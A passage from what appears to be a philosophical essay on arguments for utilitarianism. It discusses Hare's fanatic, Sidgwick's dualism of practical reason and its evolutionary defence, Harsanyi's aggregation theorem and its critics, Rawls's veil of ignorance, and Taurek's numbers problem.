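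Preferences about other people's lives raise a similar difficulty. Gibbard's example is a person who wants a big funeral, and Elstein's is someone who cares very much about Venice and so wants it to survive. I can understand what it would be like to care about Venice without now wanting it to survive, if I were that person, long after I could know anything about it. Gibbard and Elstein conclude that conditional reflection does not cover such "external" preferences. This solves a problem for utilitarians, because otherwise a person with many well-wishers would count for more than a person with none. Hare did not initially think the restriction was needed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he wrote sometimes of preferences in general and sometimes only of interests. This is awkward if the logic of "ought" is meant to settle which preferences count.

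### The fanatic

One of Hare's examples of a fanatic is a man who wants homosexuals put in prison. The man has fully imagined being a homosexual in prison, and he sincerely accepts that he should go to prison too if he were homosexual. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare admitted that universalisability gave him no argument against such a person.

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare thought he could answer a man whose ideals lead him to want homosexuals imprisoned. On Hare's later view, an ideal is just a preference with a universal content, and it counts according to its strength, like any other preference. The man must therefore weigh his wish against all the preferences of the people he would imprison, which he has acquired by conditional reflection. If he goes ahead although theirs are stronger, he is giving his own wish extra weight because it is his, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism. He may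 persecute them only if his wish is stronger, and Hare thought this very unlikely.

A large number of fanatics could still be a problem. Suppose that one prisoner minds prison with strength 500, and a thousand people each want him there with strength 1. Their combined preferences outweigh his by two to one. Hare had a further defence, which relied on his distinction between everyday and critical moral thinking. Elstein points out that the problem is less serious if Gibbard is right about external preferences. On Gibbard's view, a fanatic who imagines being another fanatic doesn't acquire the other man's wish to see people in prison, so each of the thousand has only his own preference, of strength 1, to weigh against the prisoner's 500.

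Elstein also doubts that a single fanatic could have a strong enough preference. To compare preferences between people, he assumes that each person's preferences, taken together, are as strong as anyone else's. Avoiding prison would rank near the top for almost anyone, so even if the fanatic wants his ideal more than anything else, that preference could outweigh at most one victim's wish to avoid prison.

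But setting external preferences aside creates a new difficulty, which Hare pointed out in 1988. The fanatic already has his ideal and doesn't need conditional reflection to acquire it, so he will count it when he deliberates, while everyone else leaves it out. "We cannot argue with him," Hare wrote, though he added that the fanatic can't argue with us either. If so, two people who know all the facts and reason perfectly could reach different moral conclusions, which was not supposed to be possible for Hare's archangels.

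Elstein thinks the fanatic can be answered. The fanatic knows that everyone else is right to ignore his ideal, and that he would be right to ignore it in their place. So he cannot universally prescribe treating it as a moral reason, and must stop treating it as one himself. This argument works if a consideration can be a moral reason only when people in every position ought to recognise it as one. That condition is demanding and close to the every-position reading of universalisability, and someone who believes in agent-relative reasons will reject it.

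Like Singer, Hare treats moral convictions as preferences, and setting external preferences aside makes the result odder. The conviction of the woman who opposes slavery in a slave-owning society would then count for nobody but her, and slavery would be wrong by this method only because the slaves mind it so much.

### What the words can prove

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, keeps part of Hare's method without claiming that it leads all the way to utilitarianism. Hare treated prescribing as a way of preferring. Daskal is unsure whether people must conditionally reflect preferences, so he relies on moral prescriptions instead. On his account, I sometimes have to reflect what other people would prescribe in their own situations if they appreciated the values at stake. If someone's upbringing has taught her to think little of herself, I may have to give her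 interests more weight than she does. This deals with victims whom a racist society has persuaded that they are inferior, and whose actual preferences might allow the racist's rule to pass.

I have to use my own values to decide who has undervalued herself, so two careful judges may disagree. This is probably why Daskal claims only that the argument puts important limits on what people can judge. He thinks it can also support a different argument for something like utilitarianism, which Harsanyi and Gibbard based on what people would have agreed to under fair conditions. We may tell someone who complains about the agreed policy, "You'd have agreed", and Daskal offers his restricted argument in support of that retort. He believes that Harsanyi and Gibbard get relatively close to traditional utilitarianism, but not the whole way.

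Sobel denies, as Mackie did, that the meanings of "ought" and "I" are enough to make Hare's premises true. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, concedes that analysing the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian. But he argues that Hare can still reach utilitarianism by adding some of Mackie's own arguments to the analysis.

Mackie's case against objective values, which Singer had already used against rights and ideals in *The Expanding Circle*, would reduce the fanatic's ideal to one preference among many. But the argument is no stronger for Hare than for Singer, and Mackie himself rejected objective values but did not become a utilitarian.

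## Sidgwick's appeal to self-evidence and the evolutionary defence of it

Singer eventually stopped relying on the meaning of moral words. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he recalls that for Hare the element of reason in ethics was just part of the grammar of moral language, which "wasn't really enough for me". He turned instead to Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who held that careful reflection shows a few moral principles to be true, much as it does the axioms of arithmetic. If Sidgwick is right, someone who denies that everyone's interests count equally may be using the word "ought" correctly but is failing to see that the principle is true.

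This move also changed Singer's view of what is good. In his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025), Singer writes that the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek persuaded him of hedonistic utilitarianism while they were working on their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). He links the change to their acceptance that ethics is objective. Hare had already restricted his theory to the preferences people would have if they were calm and well informed. Singer told Carroll that Sidgwick had anticipated this restriction and had also asked whether reason shows that some things are worth preferring. Sidgwick answered that happiness is good in itself and that the other things people want for their own sake are not.

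### Sidgwick's three principles

Sidgwick's interest in method began with a practical problem. According to Skelton's *Sidgwick's Ethics* (2025), a fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, required its holder to profess the doctrines of the Church of England, and by 1869 Sidgwick no longer believed all of them. Common-sense morality did not tell him whether the good he could do as a fellow would excuse the dishonesty. He resigned, and *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) grew out of his thinking about the decision.

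Sidgwick set four tests for a self-evident principle. It must be clear and precise, still seem evident after careful reflection, and be consistent with other self-evident principles, and we must be able to explain away any disagreement about it. He thought that the familiar rules of morality fail these tests. For example, everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but they disagree about whether a promise still binds after circumstances have changed.

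Sidgwick thought three principles did better. The first, justice, is a cautious version of step 1. In *Methods of Ethics*, he wrote that it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are two different individuals. He thought this principle did little more than put the burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way he would complain of himself. So, unlike Hare, Sidgwick did not expect universalisability to lead to equal weight for everyone's interests, which he derived from a separate principle.

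Prudence, the second principle, concerns a single life. In Sidgwick's words, "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The date alone is no reason to care more about one moment than another. A person may still prefer a present good because it is more certain, and a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if she will be better able to enjoy it. Sidgwick thought of a person's good as a mathematical whole whose parts fall at different times.

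He then built up the good of everyone in the same way, with individuals as the parts. Two claims about this larger whole seemed self-evident to him:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than any other's, unless there is reason to think that more good is likely to result in one case than in the other.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, as far as he can achieve it, and not merely at a particular part of it.

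From these he derived the principle of benevolence, that each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller, or where he is less certain of it or less able to bring it about.

Singer stresses that "the point of view of the universe" does not imply that the universe has a point of view. The phrase means a view that takes everyone's good into account and favours nobody's. Sidgwick's conclusion needs both claims. A gatherer who accepts only the first can agree that her hunger is no more important than a stranger's and still see no reason to feed the stranger. If she accepts only the second, she aims at good generally but may think that her own meals are an especially valuable part of it.

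Sidgwick believed that ordinary people already accept something like benevolence. He imagined asking a "plain man" whether it would be morally right to pursue his own happiness by sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, when nobody else would gain, and was sure the man would say no. But elsewhere in the book, in a passage Skelton quotes, Sidgwick reports that common sense requires sacrifices when the benefit to others "very decidedly outweighs" the loss. A plain man might well agree to miss lunch so that a starving person can eat, but refuse to miss it for someone slightly hungrier than he is, so his answer to Sidgwick's question would depend on which case he had in mind.

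### One axiom among several

Sidgwick's principle of benevolence also has trouble meeting his own tests. People accept it while it is vague, just as they accept the rule about promises. But once it is precise enough to mean that we should aim *only* at the general good, it fails the test about disagreement because, as Skelton notes, Ross rejects it.

Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that the problem arises because Sidgwick never clearly grasped Ross's idea of a duty that holds other things being equal. If people ought to keep their promises other things being equal, a promise can give way to a more important duty and still count for something. A defender of the rule therefore doesn't have to list its exceptions, and disagreement about them doesn't show that the rule is doubtful.

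Sidgwick partly conceded the point. Near the end of the book, he wrote that his reasoning only shows the utilitarian principle to be "one moral axiom" and "does not prove that it is sole or supreme". To complete the case, he argued that the rules of common sense are vague and conflict with one another, and that people who try to settle the conflicts end up appealing to the general happiness. Skelton thinks this argument treats the rules unfairly. Sidgwick rejected them partly for failing to give clear guidance, yet he admitted that his own principles are too abstract to settle particular cases, and that the familiar rules guide ordinary people well enough in ordinary circumstances.

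A modest version of step 3 remains, on which everyone's good counts equally so far as we have a duty to do good. Ross could accept this and still believe in a separate duty to keep promises. An egoist, however, denies that we have any duty to do good.

### The egoist and the dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick thought that whether a utilitarian can persuade an egoist depends on how the egoist states his view. If the egoist says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, he is claiming that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not only for him. The utilitarian can reply that, from that point of view, the egoist's happiness cannot be more important than anyone else's equal happiness, so he has to accept that other people's happiness is good from that point of view too.

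But the egoist may claim only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, which gives the utilitarian no premise to argue from. Sidgwick held that nobody can prove to him that the difference between his own happiness and another's is not "for him all-important", the phrase that Moore later attacked. The utilitarian can at most show him that helping others usually promotes his own happiness.

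Sidgwick took this egoist seriously. He thought that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is concerned with the quality of his own existence in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's. Sidgwick anticipated the objection Parfit raised in 1984, that an egoist who asks why he should care about other people can be asked why he should care about his own future. But he did not press the question, because according to common sense people do not need a reason to look after themselves.

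It seemed evident to Sidgwick that he ought not to prefer his own lesser good to the greater good of another, but he also held that it is irrational for a person to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. A person can usually satisfy both principles, since honest and helpful people tend to do well. Sometimes the principles conflict, as when a soldier can save his comrades only by dying. Philosophers call Sidgwick's acceptance of both principles the dualism of practical reason.

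A God who rewarded duty and punished its neglect would remove the conflict by making it always in a person's interest to do right. Sidgwick looked for an intuition that such a God exists, or that people who do their duty will be adequately rewarded, but found only a desire for this to be true. He also looked for evidence, and in 1882 helped to found the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated mediums and reports of telepathy. One of his main aims was to learn whether anything of a person survives death, but he did not believe he had found out.

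Sidgwick thought that unless duty and self-interest can be reconciled, we need not abandon morality, but we must give up hope of making it completely rational. When the two conflict, reason is "divided against itself" and no longer moves a person either way, so he acts on whichever non-rational impulse is stronger. Sidgwick ended by wondering whether we might assume that duty and self-interest coincide, because our practical thinking would otherwise contradict itself, but he left that question to other philosophers. People seem to accept some general beliefs about nature on no better grounds.

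Some commentators deny that there is any contradiction. On a reading that Skelton discusses, the words "from the point of view of the universe" apply to the second claim as well as the first, so that it is only from that point of view that I ought to aim at good generally. An egoist could accept this and add that, from his own point of view, he ought to aim at his own good. The two principles are then consistent, but benevolence no longer gives him a reason to change what he does.

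### What evolution is supposed to explain

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to settle the matter in favour of benevolence. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews described their later book as an attempt to be "even more Sidgwickian than Sidgwick himself".

They began from a challenge by the philosopher Sharon Street. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, then either evolution had no tendency to lead us to them, in which case we would need great luck to have the right beliefs, or it somehow favoured creatures who grasped them. Street finds the second implausible, because we can explain why our ancestors' values helped them survive without supposing the values were true. She concludes that there are no such independent truths.

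Sidgwick had faced an early version of this problem. Darwin had suggested that if people lived as hive bees do, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick allowed that such considerations might discredit particular rules, but not principles as abstract as benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this reply into an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. We should not trust an intuition if we can plausibly explain it as the product of evolution, or of some other process that does not track the truth.
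2. We can explain the belief that we have special reason to favour ourselves and our families in this way, because our ancestors left more descendants if they favoured themselves and their kin.
3. We cannot explain the belief in universal benevolence in this way, because giving equal weight to the good of strangers would not have helped anyone to reproduce.
4. Evolution did give us a general ability to reason, which was useful in many ways. This ability also lets us grasp truths that had no survival value, and benevolence may be one of them.
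5. So egoism loses its claim to be self-evident, benevolence keeps its claim, and practical reason is no longer divided.

As Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality*, an explanation of this kind can take away a person's justification for believing egoism, but it cannot show that egoism is false. Taking away the justification would be enough here, since Sidgwick's case for egoism rested on how evident it seemed to him.

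But premise 2 of this argument is about the wrong belief. Egoism is the view that I have reason to promote *only* my own good, and natural selection would hardly favour that. A person who cared nothing for her children would leave few descendants, and other members of a small group would soon learn not to cooperate with a thoroughly selfish person. Kahane suspects that evolution is more likely to explain why most people reject egoism. Crisp (2025), also titled *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, agrees that evolution would favour concern for one's relatives with some bias towards oneself, rather than pure egoism or pure impartiality. So the argument threatens pure egoism no more than it threatens benevolence. If someone objects that a bias towards oneself is useful, an egoist can answer that arithmetic is useful too, and this does not make us doubt that 7 + 5 =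 12.

This is a serious problem for resolving Sidgwick's dualism, because Sidgwick could not reconcile egoism with benevolence. The argument does better against the common belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that someone might justify this belief, but not by starting from how strongly people feel it. Crisp replies that the same holds for benevolence. He also doubts their evidence that thinkers in different traditions have converged on it. They appeal to Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, but the duties to others in these traditions mostly depend on roles or reciprocity, and all five allow some self-love.

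### Kahane's dilemma

In his main objection, Kahane grants everything that de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe about evolution. They admit that benevolence, which requires us to count everyone's good equally, gives no guidance until we know what people's good consists of. Hedonists answer that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. Yet few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad. Street remarks that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have had few descendants. By premise 1 of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument, then, we should not trust the belief that pain is bad either.

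Only strange views about a good life would pass this test, such as the view that a good life consists in ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths or in celibate communion with God. A theory that combined one of these views with benevolence would be utilitarian in form, but it would give rescuers no direct reason to relieve the pain of someone with a crushed leg.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already argued that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, no theory has an advantage, and we can go back to whatever reasons we had for preferring one of them. Kahane compares us to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they all believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they should stop believing in it rather than resume their argument.

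There are other ways to defend the belief that pain is bad, but Kahane argues that each also rescues partiality. We might hold that reason independently confirms what evolution disposed us to believe. Sidgwick thought this about egoism, and many parents think it about their duties to their children. We might instead assume that pain is bad and infer that evolution happened to give us a true belief about it. A mother can also assume that she has a special reason to feed her daughter, and infer that evolution happened to give her a true belief about that. Or we might agree with Street that there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, so the evolutionary origin of a belief is no reason to distrust it. But then the evolutionary origin of partiality is no reason to distrust it either, and complete impartiality becomes very hard to defend, because most people's attitudes are partial.

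So the evolutionary argument undermines either both partiality and the belief that suffering is bad, or neither. Kahane reports that Singer once told him he would be inclined to give up moral realism if he could not answer the evolutionary challenge to it. Giving up realism would save the belief that suffering is bad but lose the argument for benevolence.

A hedonist's best reply is probably that we know pain is bad from feeling it, not from an intuition. Singer seems to have something like this in mind when he tells Carroll that anyone who takes the wider view and understands what suffering is can see that it is bad. Partiality has no comparable support, since a mother cannot tell just from how her love for her daughter feels that she ought to put the child first. Kahane answers that we learn what pain is like by feeling it, but that believing it is bad is a further step, which evolution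 may still explain. This seems right, although it is hard to imagine someone who fully knows what agony is like and wonders whether it is bad for the person in it.

Even if this reply succeeds, it gives the egoist no reason to change his view. He already knows from experience that pain is bad. He doubts that someone else's pain gives *him* a reason to act, and experiencing his own pain cannot settle that.

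### Crisp's doubts about egoism

Crisp defended a dualism like Sidgwick's in a 2006 book, but has since become less confident of its egoist half, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. He compares two choices. In the first, the options differ only in that one produces more happiness, and Crisp thinks no reasonable person can deny that there is some reason to choose it. In the second, I do better under one option, another innocent person does better under the other, and everything else is equal. My reason to favour myself here rests entirely on my being one of these people and not the other, which Crisp now finds a less secure basis for a rational judgement.

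Crisp imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants of one throw away value for no reason, and the inhabitants of the other willingly sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to who is who. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group.

This is persuasive against pure egoism. If I can make a stranger happier without making anyone worse off, it is odd to think I have no reason to. But it falls well short of establishing step 3. Someone can accept that a stranger's happiness always gives her a reason and still think that her own gives her a stronger one. The second planet doesn't count against her view either, because people may be free to give up their own good without being required to.

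Crisp also suspects that egoism depends on a doubtful picture of the self. If a person is only a series of connected experiences, as Hume thought, an egoist can still try to make his own series as good as possible. On a more radical view, which Crisp associates with Buddhism, there are only moments of consciousness and no selves. It is then hard to say what "my own good" refers to, though it still makes sense to say that a world with less suffering is better. But Crisp notes that on this view we may also have to give up talk of actions and reasons. A utilitarian who defeated egoism in this way might be left with a ranking of outcomes but no one who ought to bring about the best one.

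Singer wrote the foreword to the journal issue in which Crisp's article appeared, and he declined to answer his critics there in detail. He thinks he can do more good at his age by working against factory farming, climate change and extreme poverty, and he invites younger philosophers to reply for him. Crisp no longer thinks that either side should be confident. He believes that philosophers who are equally careful and well informed should suspend judgement when they disagree, even if one view still seems true to them. Sidgwick's fourth test already suggested this, because an unexplained disagreement about a principle counts against its being self-evident, and careful philosophers have disagreed about both egoism and benevolence since he wrote.

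## Why equal weight for everyone does not settle how to combine their interests

Sidgwick's picture of the general good as a mathematical whole, with individuals as its parts, suggests adding their goods together. Step 4 needs this addition, because it measures how good an outcome is by the total satisfaction of interests, but his claim that everyone's good is equally important does not supply it. (Step 4 also says that people ought to bring about the best outcome. That is a separate claim, since there may be limits on what a person may do to achieve it.)

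### Three impartial rules

Suppose three people can organise their work in two ways. If they share everything, each will have a well-being of 9. If they each keep what they produce, their levels of well-being will be 20, 8 and 2. We can write these outcomes as (9, 9, 9) and (20, 8, 2), with one number for each person.

Economists make the idea of equal importance exact with a condition called anonymity: swapping who holds which level of well-being leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. So (20, 8, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 20, 8), even if the person doing the ranking is one of the three. But anonymity doesn't determine how either of these compares with (9, 9, 9). At least three rules satisfy it:

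| Rule | (9, 9, 9) | (20, 8, 2) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's well-being | 27 | 30 | (20, 8, 2) |
| Compare the worst-off people first | 9 | 2 | (9, 9, 9) |
| Add up the square roots | 9 | about 8.7 | (9, 9, 9) |

The rule about the worst off, often called leximin, considers the second worst off only to break a tie. Adding square roots gives priority to people who have less, because raising someone from 2 to 3 adds about 0.32 to the sum, while raising someone from 19 to 20 adds only about 0.11. Philosophers call this kind of view prioritarian. The figures for well-being already take declining marginal utility into account, so prioritarians are making a further claim, that an equal gain in *well-being* matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

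Prioritarians are impartial between people, even though they count the same gain for more at welfare level 2 than at 19. If the two people swapped levels, the extra weight would go to the other person, so nobody gets it for being who they are. A utilitarian might still object that prioritarians do not give like interests equal weight. Singer's principle does exclude prioritarianism, because it requires equal weight for equal gains, which is a stronger requirement than impartiality between people. The classical utilitarians did little to defend this stronger requirement. As Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each individual but never tried to justify summing.

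### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi supplied a justification in 1955. He imagined an observer who judges which options are better for society, including options with uncertain results. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out his assumptions:

1. Each individual's preferences obey expected utility theory.
2. The observer's preferences obey it too.
3. The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers an option and nobody prefers the alternative, the observer prefers that option as well. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

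John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from a few axioms in the 1940s. It applies to lotteries, which are options whose possible results have known probabilities. The theory gives each result a number, its utility, and ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A lottery with an equal chance of a result with utility 10 or one with utility 4 has an expected utility of 7.

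Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant, and that every weight must be positive. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the observer. Her verdict can therefore depend only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the value of the toss to each individual is halfway between the values of the two lotteries, and by assumption 2 the same is true for the observer. Only weighted sums plus a constant always behave this way, so a function that curves, such as a sum of square roots, is ruled out.

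Impartiality plays no part in this proof. Suppose the third person in the example is the observer's daughter, and the observer counts her interests three times. The observer then values (9, 9, 9) at 45 and (20, 8, 2) at 34. She is partial, yet she satisfies all three assumptions and adds up everyone's weighted interests. If we also require anonymity, her daughter's weight must equal everyone else's. So the adding comes from expected utility and the Pareto principle, and impartiality only makes the weights equal.

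Equal weights mean nothing unless everyone's utility is measured on a common scale. If we measured the daughter's utility in units a tenth of the size, her weight would have to fall to a tenth to leave the observer's ranking unchanged. Establishing a common scale is a separate task, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a later version of the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights without one. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi against other objections, accepts that his theorem establishes at most a weighted utilitarianism.

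Once we have anonymity and a common scale, we can see how the assumptions force a choice between the two outcomes:

1. By anonymity, (20, 8, 2), (2, 20, 8) and (8, 2, 20) are equally good.
2. By expected utility, a lottery that gives each of these a one-third chance is exactly as good as any one of them.
3. This lottery gives each person an expected utility of 10, so everyone prefers it to a certain 9. By the Pareto principle, it is better than (9, 9, 9).
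4. So (20, 8, 2) is better than (9, 9, 9).

Prioritarians must reject one of these steps. If they add the square roots of people's utilities in each possible result, the lottery is worth 8.7 and (9, 9, 9) is worth 9, so they deny step 3 and oppose something that everyone wants. If they add the square roots of people's *expected* utilities, the lottery is worth about 9.5. The lottery is then better than every result it could have, which contradicts step 2. The same dilemma arises for leximin.

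It isn't obvious that the Pareto principle should take priority. All three people would choose the lottery, but they know that one of them will end up with 2, and an observer might be thinking of that person. Unanimity is less persuasive when people agree for incompatible reasons. Two people might both support a venture that will earn one of them 20 and cost the other 10, because each is 60 per cent sure of being the winner. Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In 1995 he proved that if two people with different utilities also disagree about probabilities, no observer can satisfy the counterparts of all Harsanyi's assumptions. Harsanyi avoided the problem by giving everyone the same probabilities.

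Harsanyi's theorem also adds people's preferences as they stand, including their concern for one another. As with Hare's method, people with many well-wishers may then count for more. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) describes an anonymous rule that combines people's concerns for one another by a geometric mean instead of a sum. The rule respects a weaker kind of unanimity but violates the full Pareto principle. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), an observer who violates that principle only slightly must still come close to adding preferences.

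### Diamond's coin toss

Most critics of the theorem have attacked assumption 2 instead. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. A doctor could toss a coin or simply give the kidney to the patient in the nearer bed. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) uses this case to explain an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. One patient gets the kidney either way, and by anonymity it makes no difference which, so expected utility implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving the kidney to the nearer patient. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the other patient a "fair shake".

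If he is right, the observer may value a lottery more than any of its results, and the derivation above fails at step 2. Utilitarians could still be right about (20, 8, 2), but they would need another argument for it.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who judge for society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. The economist Amartya Sen answered that the example is meant to test whether expected utility is such a standard. Harsanyi also suggested that a "great lottery of life" had already given both patients a chance of being in the nearer bed, so another lottery would add nothing. I doubt that this would satisfy the patient in the farther bed, who has never had the kind of chance at the kidney that a doctor could arrange.

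The philosopher John Broome offered a better reply. Being refused a kidney after a fair toss differs from being refused one without a toss, so we should describe these as different outcomes. If unfair treatment is itself bad for a patient, the toss leads to a better outcome, and preferring it is consistent with expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson think there is some truth in this, but that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Broome's reply also creates a problem for utilitarians. The more that fairness enters the description of people's well-being, the less we can learn from the theorem about how to weigh the benefits people originally had in mind.

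Bradley and Stefánsson explore relaxing expected utility for the patients as well. A patient may value an even chance of a kidney at more than half the value of the kidney itself. If the kidney is worth 1 and an even chance of it is worth 0.6, the toss gives the two patients a total of 1.2. An observer who adds up the value of their prospects will therefore prefer the toss to giving one of them the kidney outright, which totals 1. They find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory can support the toss only with rather contrived assumptions, but that a theory on which people value chances for their own sake does better.

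### Whether Harsanyi's utilities measure well-being

Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem is about von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which come from people's preferences between lotteries. Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that these utilities may not be the same as well-being. They rank outcomes in the same order as well-being does, but they need not show how much better one outcome is than another.

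Suppose a woman is indifferent between a well-being of 9 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 36. The gamble's average is 18, so she is very cautious. The square root of her well-being represents this preference, since the square root of 9 is 3, which is halfway between the square roots of 0 and 36. If everybody is like her, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is the sum of the *square roots* of people's well-being. The observer then prefers (9, 9, 9), and the theorem supports the prioritarian.

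Harsanyi never quite accepted the point. He called Sen's refusal to equate the two quantities a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", since Sen offered no other way to measure the size of a person's gain. Sen thought people can judge it by introspection. Mongin and Pivato agree that Harsanyi's assumptions do not make his utilities a measure of well-being, but they think further axioms could. They add that critics often go from claiming that the utilities "might not be" such a measure to claiming that they "are not".

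Greaves goes further in Harsanyi's defence, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to any precise quantity. People understood what it meant for one life to be better than another, but nothing settled whether the difference between two lives was exactly twice the difference between two others. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this, and showed that overall good is the sum of people's well-being when well-being is measured that way. On her view, he did not confuse two quantities, because there was no other precise quantity to confuse with his.

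She may be right about the history of the word, but this makes the disagreement between utilitarians and prioritarians harder to see without settling it. If the cautious woman's square roots *are* her well-being, the person I called prioritarian is a utilitarian who measures well-being differently. But the people who disagreed about whether to choose (9, 9, 9) will still disagree about which life to improve.

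### Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's veil

Harsanyi had another argument, which starts from impartiality. If we ask a poor man how society should distribute income, he may favour the poor just because he is one of them. So Harsanyi asked what a rational person would choose if he had an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's preferences as well as their income. Such a person would maximise his expected utility, which is the average of everyone's utilities. He would choose the distribution (20, 8, 2), with an average of 10, over (9, 9, 9), with an average of 9. Persson borrowed this device to repair Hare's argument.

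The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different result. The people in his "original position" choose principles of justice for their society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, a "veil of ignorance" hides from them their personal characteristics and their conceptions of the good. Rawls also gave them no basis for estimating how likely they were to be rich or poor. He argued that they would therefore follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst result is best. They would insist on equal basic liberties, and allow inequalities in income and wealth only if these benefit the worst off. Rawls called this limit on inequality the difference principle.

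Rawls's choosers distribute "primary goods" such as rights, income and opportunities, not well-being, and their principles govern a society's main institutions, not every decision. But if the numbers in the example stood for shares of income, the choosers would pick (9, 9, 9).

Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. It favours (3, 3, 3) over (2, 100, 100), and someone who lived by it would hardly dare to cross a road. It also ranks (9, 9, 20) no higher than (9, 9, 9). *Original position arguments* reports that Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs thought Rawls's reasoning better supports leximin, which avoids this last problem because it breaks ties by comparing the people who are not worst off. Gustafsson argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018) that Rawls's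 choosers would reject the difference principle even if they had no probabilities to work with.

Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances can also be questioned. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that the number of people in each social class depends on the principles a society adopts, its labour markets, its technology and much else. He thinks people choosing the most basic principles of justice could not know, and should not rely on, such contingent facts. Another difficulty, raised by Mongin and Pivato, is that a chooser who sets aside all his own preferences seems to have given up his identity, so it is unclear who is making the choice.

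The American philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Weithman is criticising, defends a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Her method starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. For (20, 8, 2) this gives 2 + (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 12) = 10, the same as before. But Buchak thinks a rational person may be more cautious and reduce these chances, for instance by squaring them. This gives 2 + (4/9 × 6) + (1/9 × 12) = 6, so a cautious chooser prefers (9, 9, 9). Unlike Rawls's choosers, this chooser would give up (9, 9, 9) for (30, 20, 8), which is worth about 14 to her. None of these choosers can favour themselves or their friends. They choose different principles because they treat risk differently, and impartiality does not determine how much risk to accept.

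### The distinction between persons

Rawls also complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thought utilitarians were wrong to balance gains and losses across a whole society as one person does within a life. Sidgwick and Singer's gatherer both reason this way. If a society leaves one person with 2 so that another can have 20, the gain goes to someone other than the person who bears the loss.

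A utilitarian can reply that he accepts that people are distinct, and counts each of them separately for that reason. He denies only that their distinctness makes a smaller total better than a larger one. So Rawls's complaint does not refute adding up people's interests, but it shows that the analogy with a single life is a poor argument for doing so.

Harsanyi's theorem does not rely on that analogy, since it derives the sum from assumptions about lotteries and unanimity, but it has a related weakness. The person who ends up with 2 is told that the outcome is as good as a lottery she would have welcomed, even though no lottery was held. The argument from the equal-chance observer is more open to this objection, because it treats the lives of many people as one person's gamble.

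### Saving one person or five

In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek rejected the idea of adding up different people's losses. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, a lifeguard can save either one drowning person or five others. Taurek thought she could show equal respect to all six by tossing a coin, which would give each of them an even chance. If she goes straight to the five, the one has no chance. Nobody would lose more than his own life, so Taurek saw no sense in which the five deaths add up to a greater loss.

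Taurek supported this with a case in which David needs a whole dose of a drug to live and five strangers each need only a fifth of it. If the drug belongs to David, most people think he may take it. Taurek argued that if five deaths were simply worse than one, David would have to give the drug up. He concluded that five deaths are not simply worse, and that a stranger to all six who owned the drug would not have to give it to the five either.

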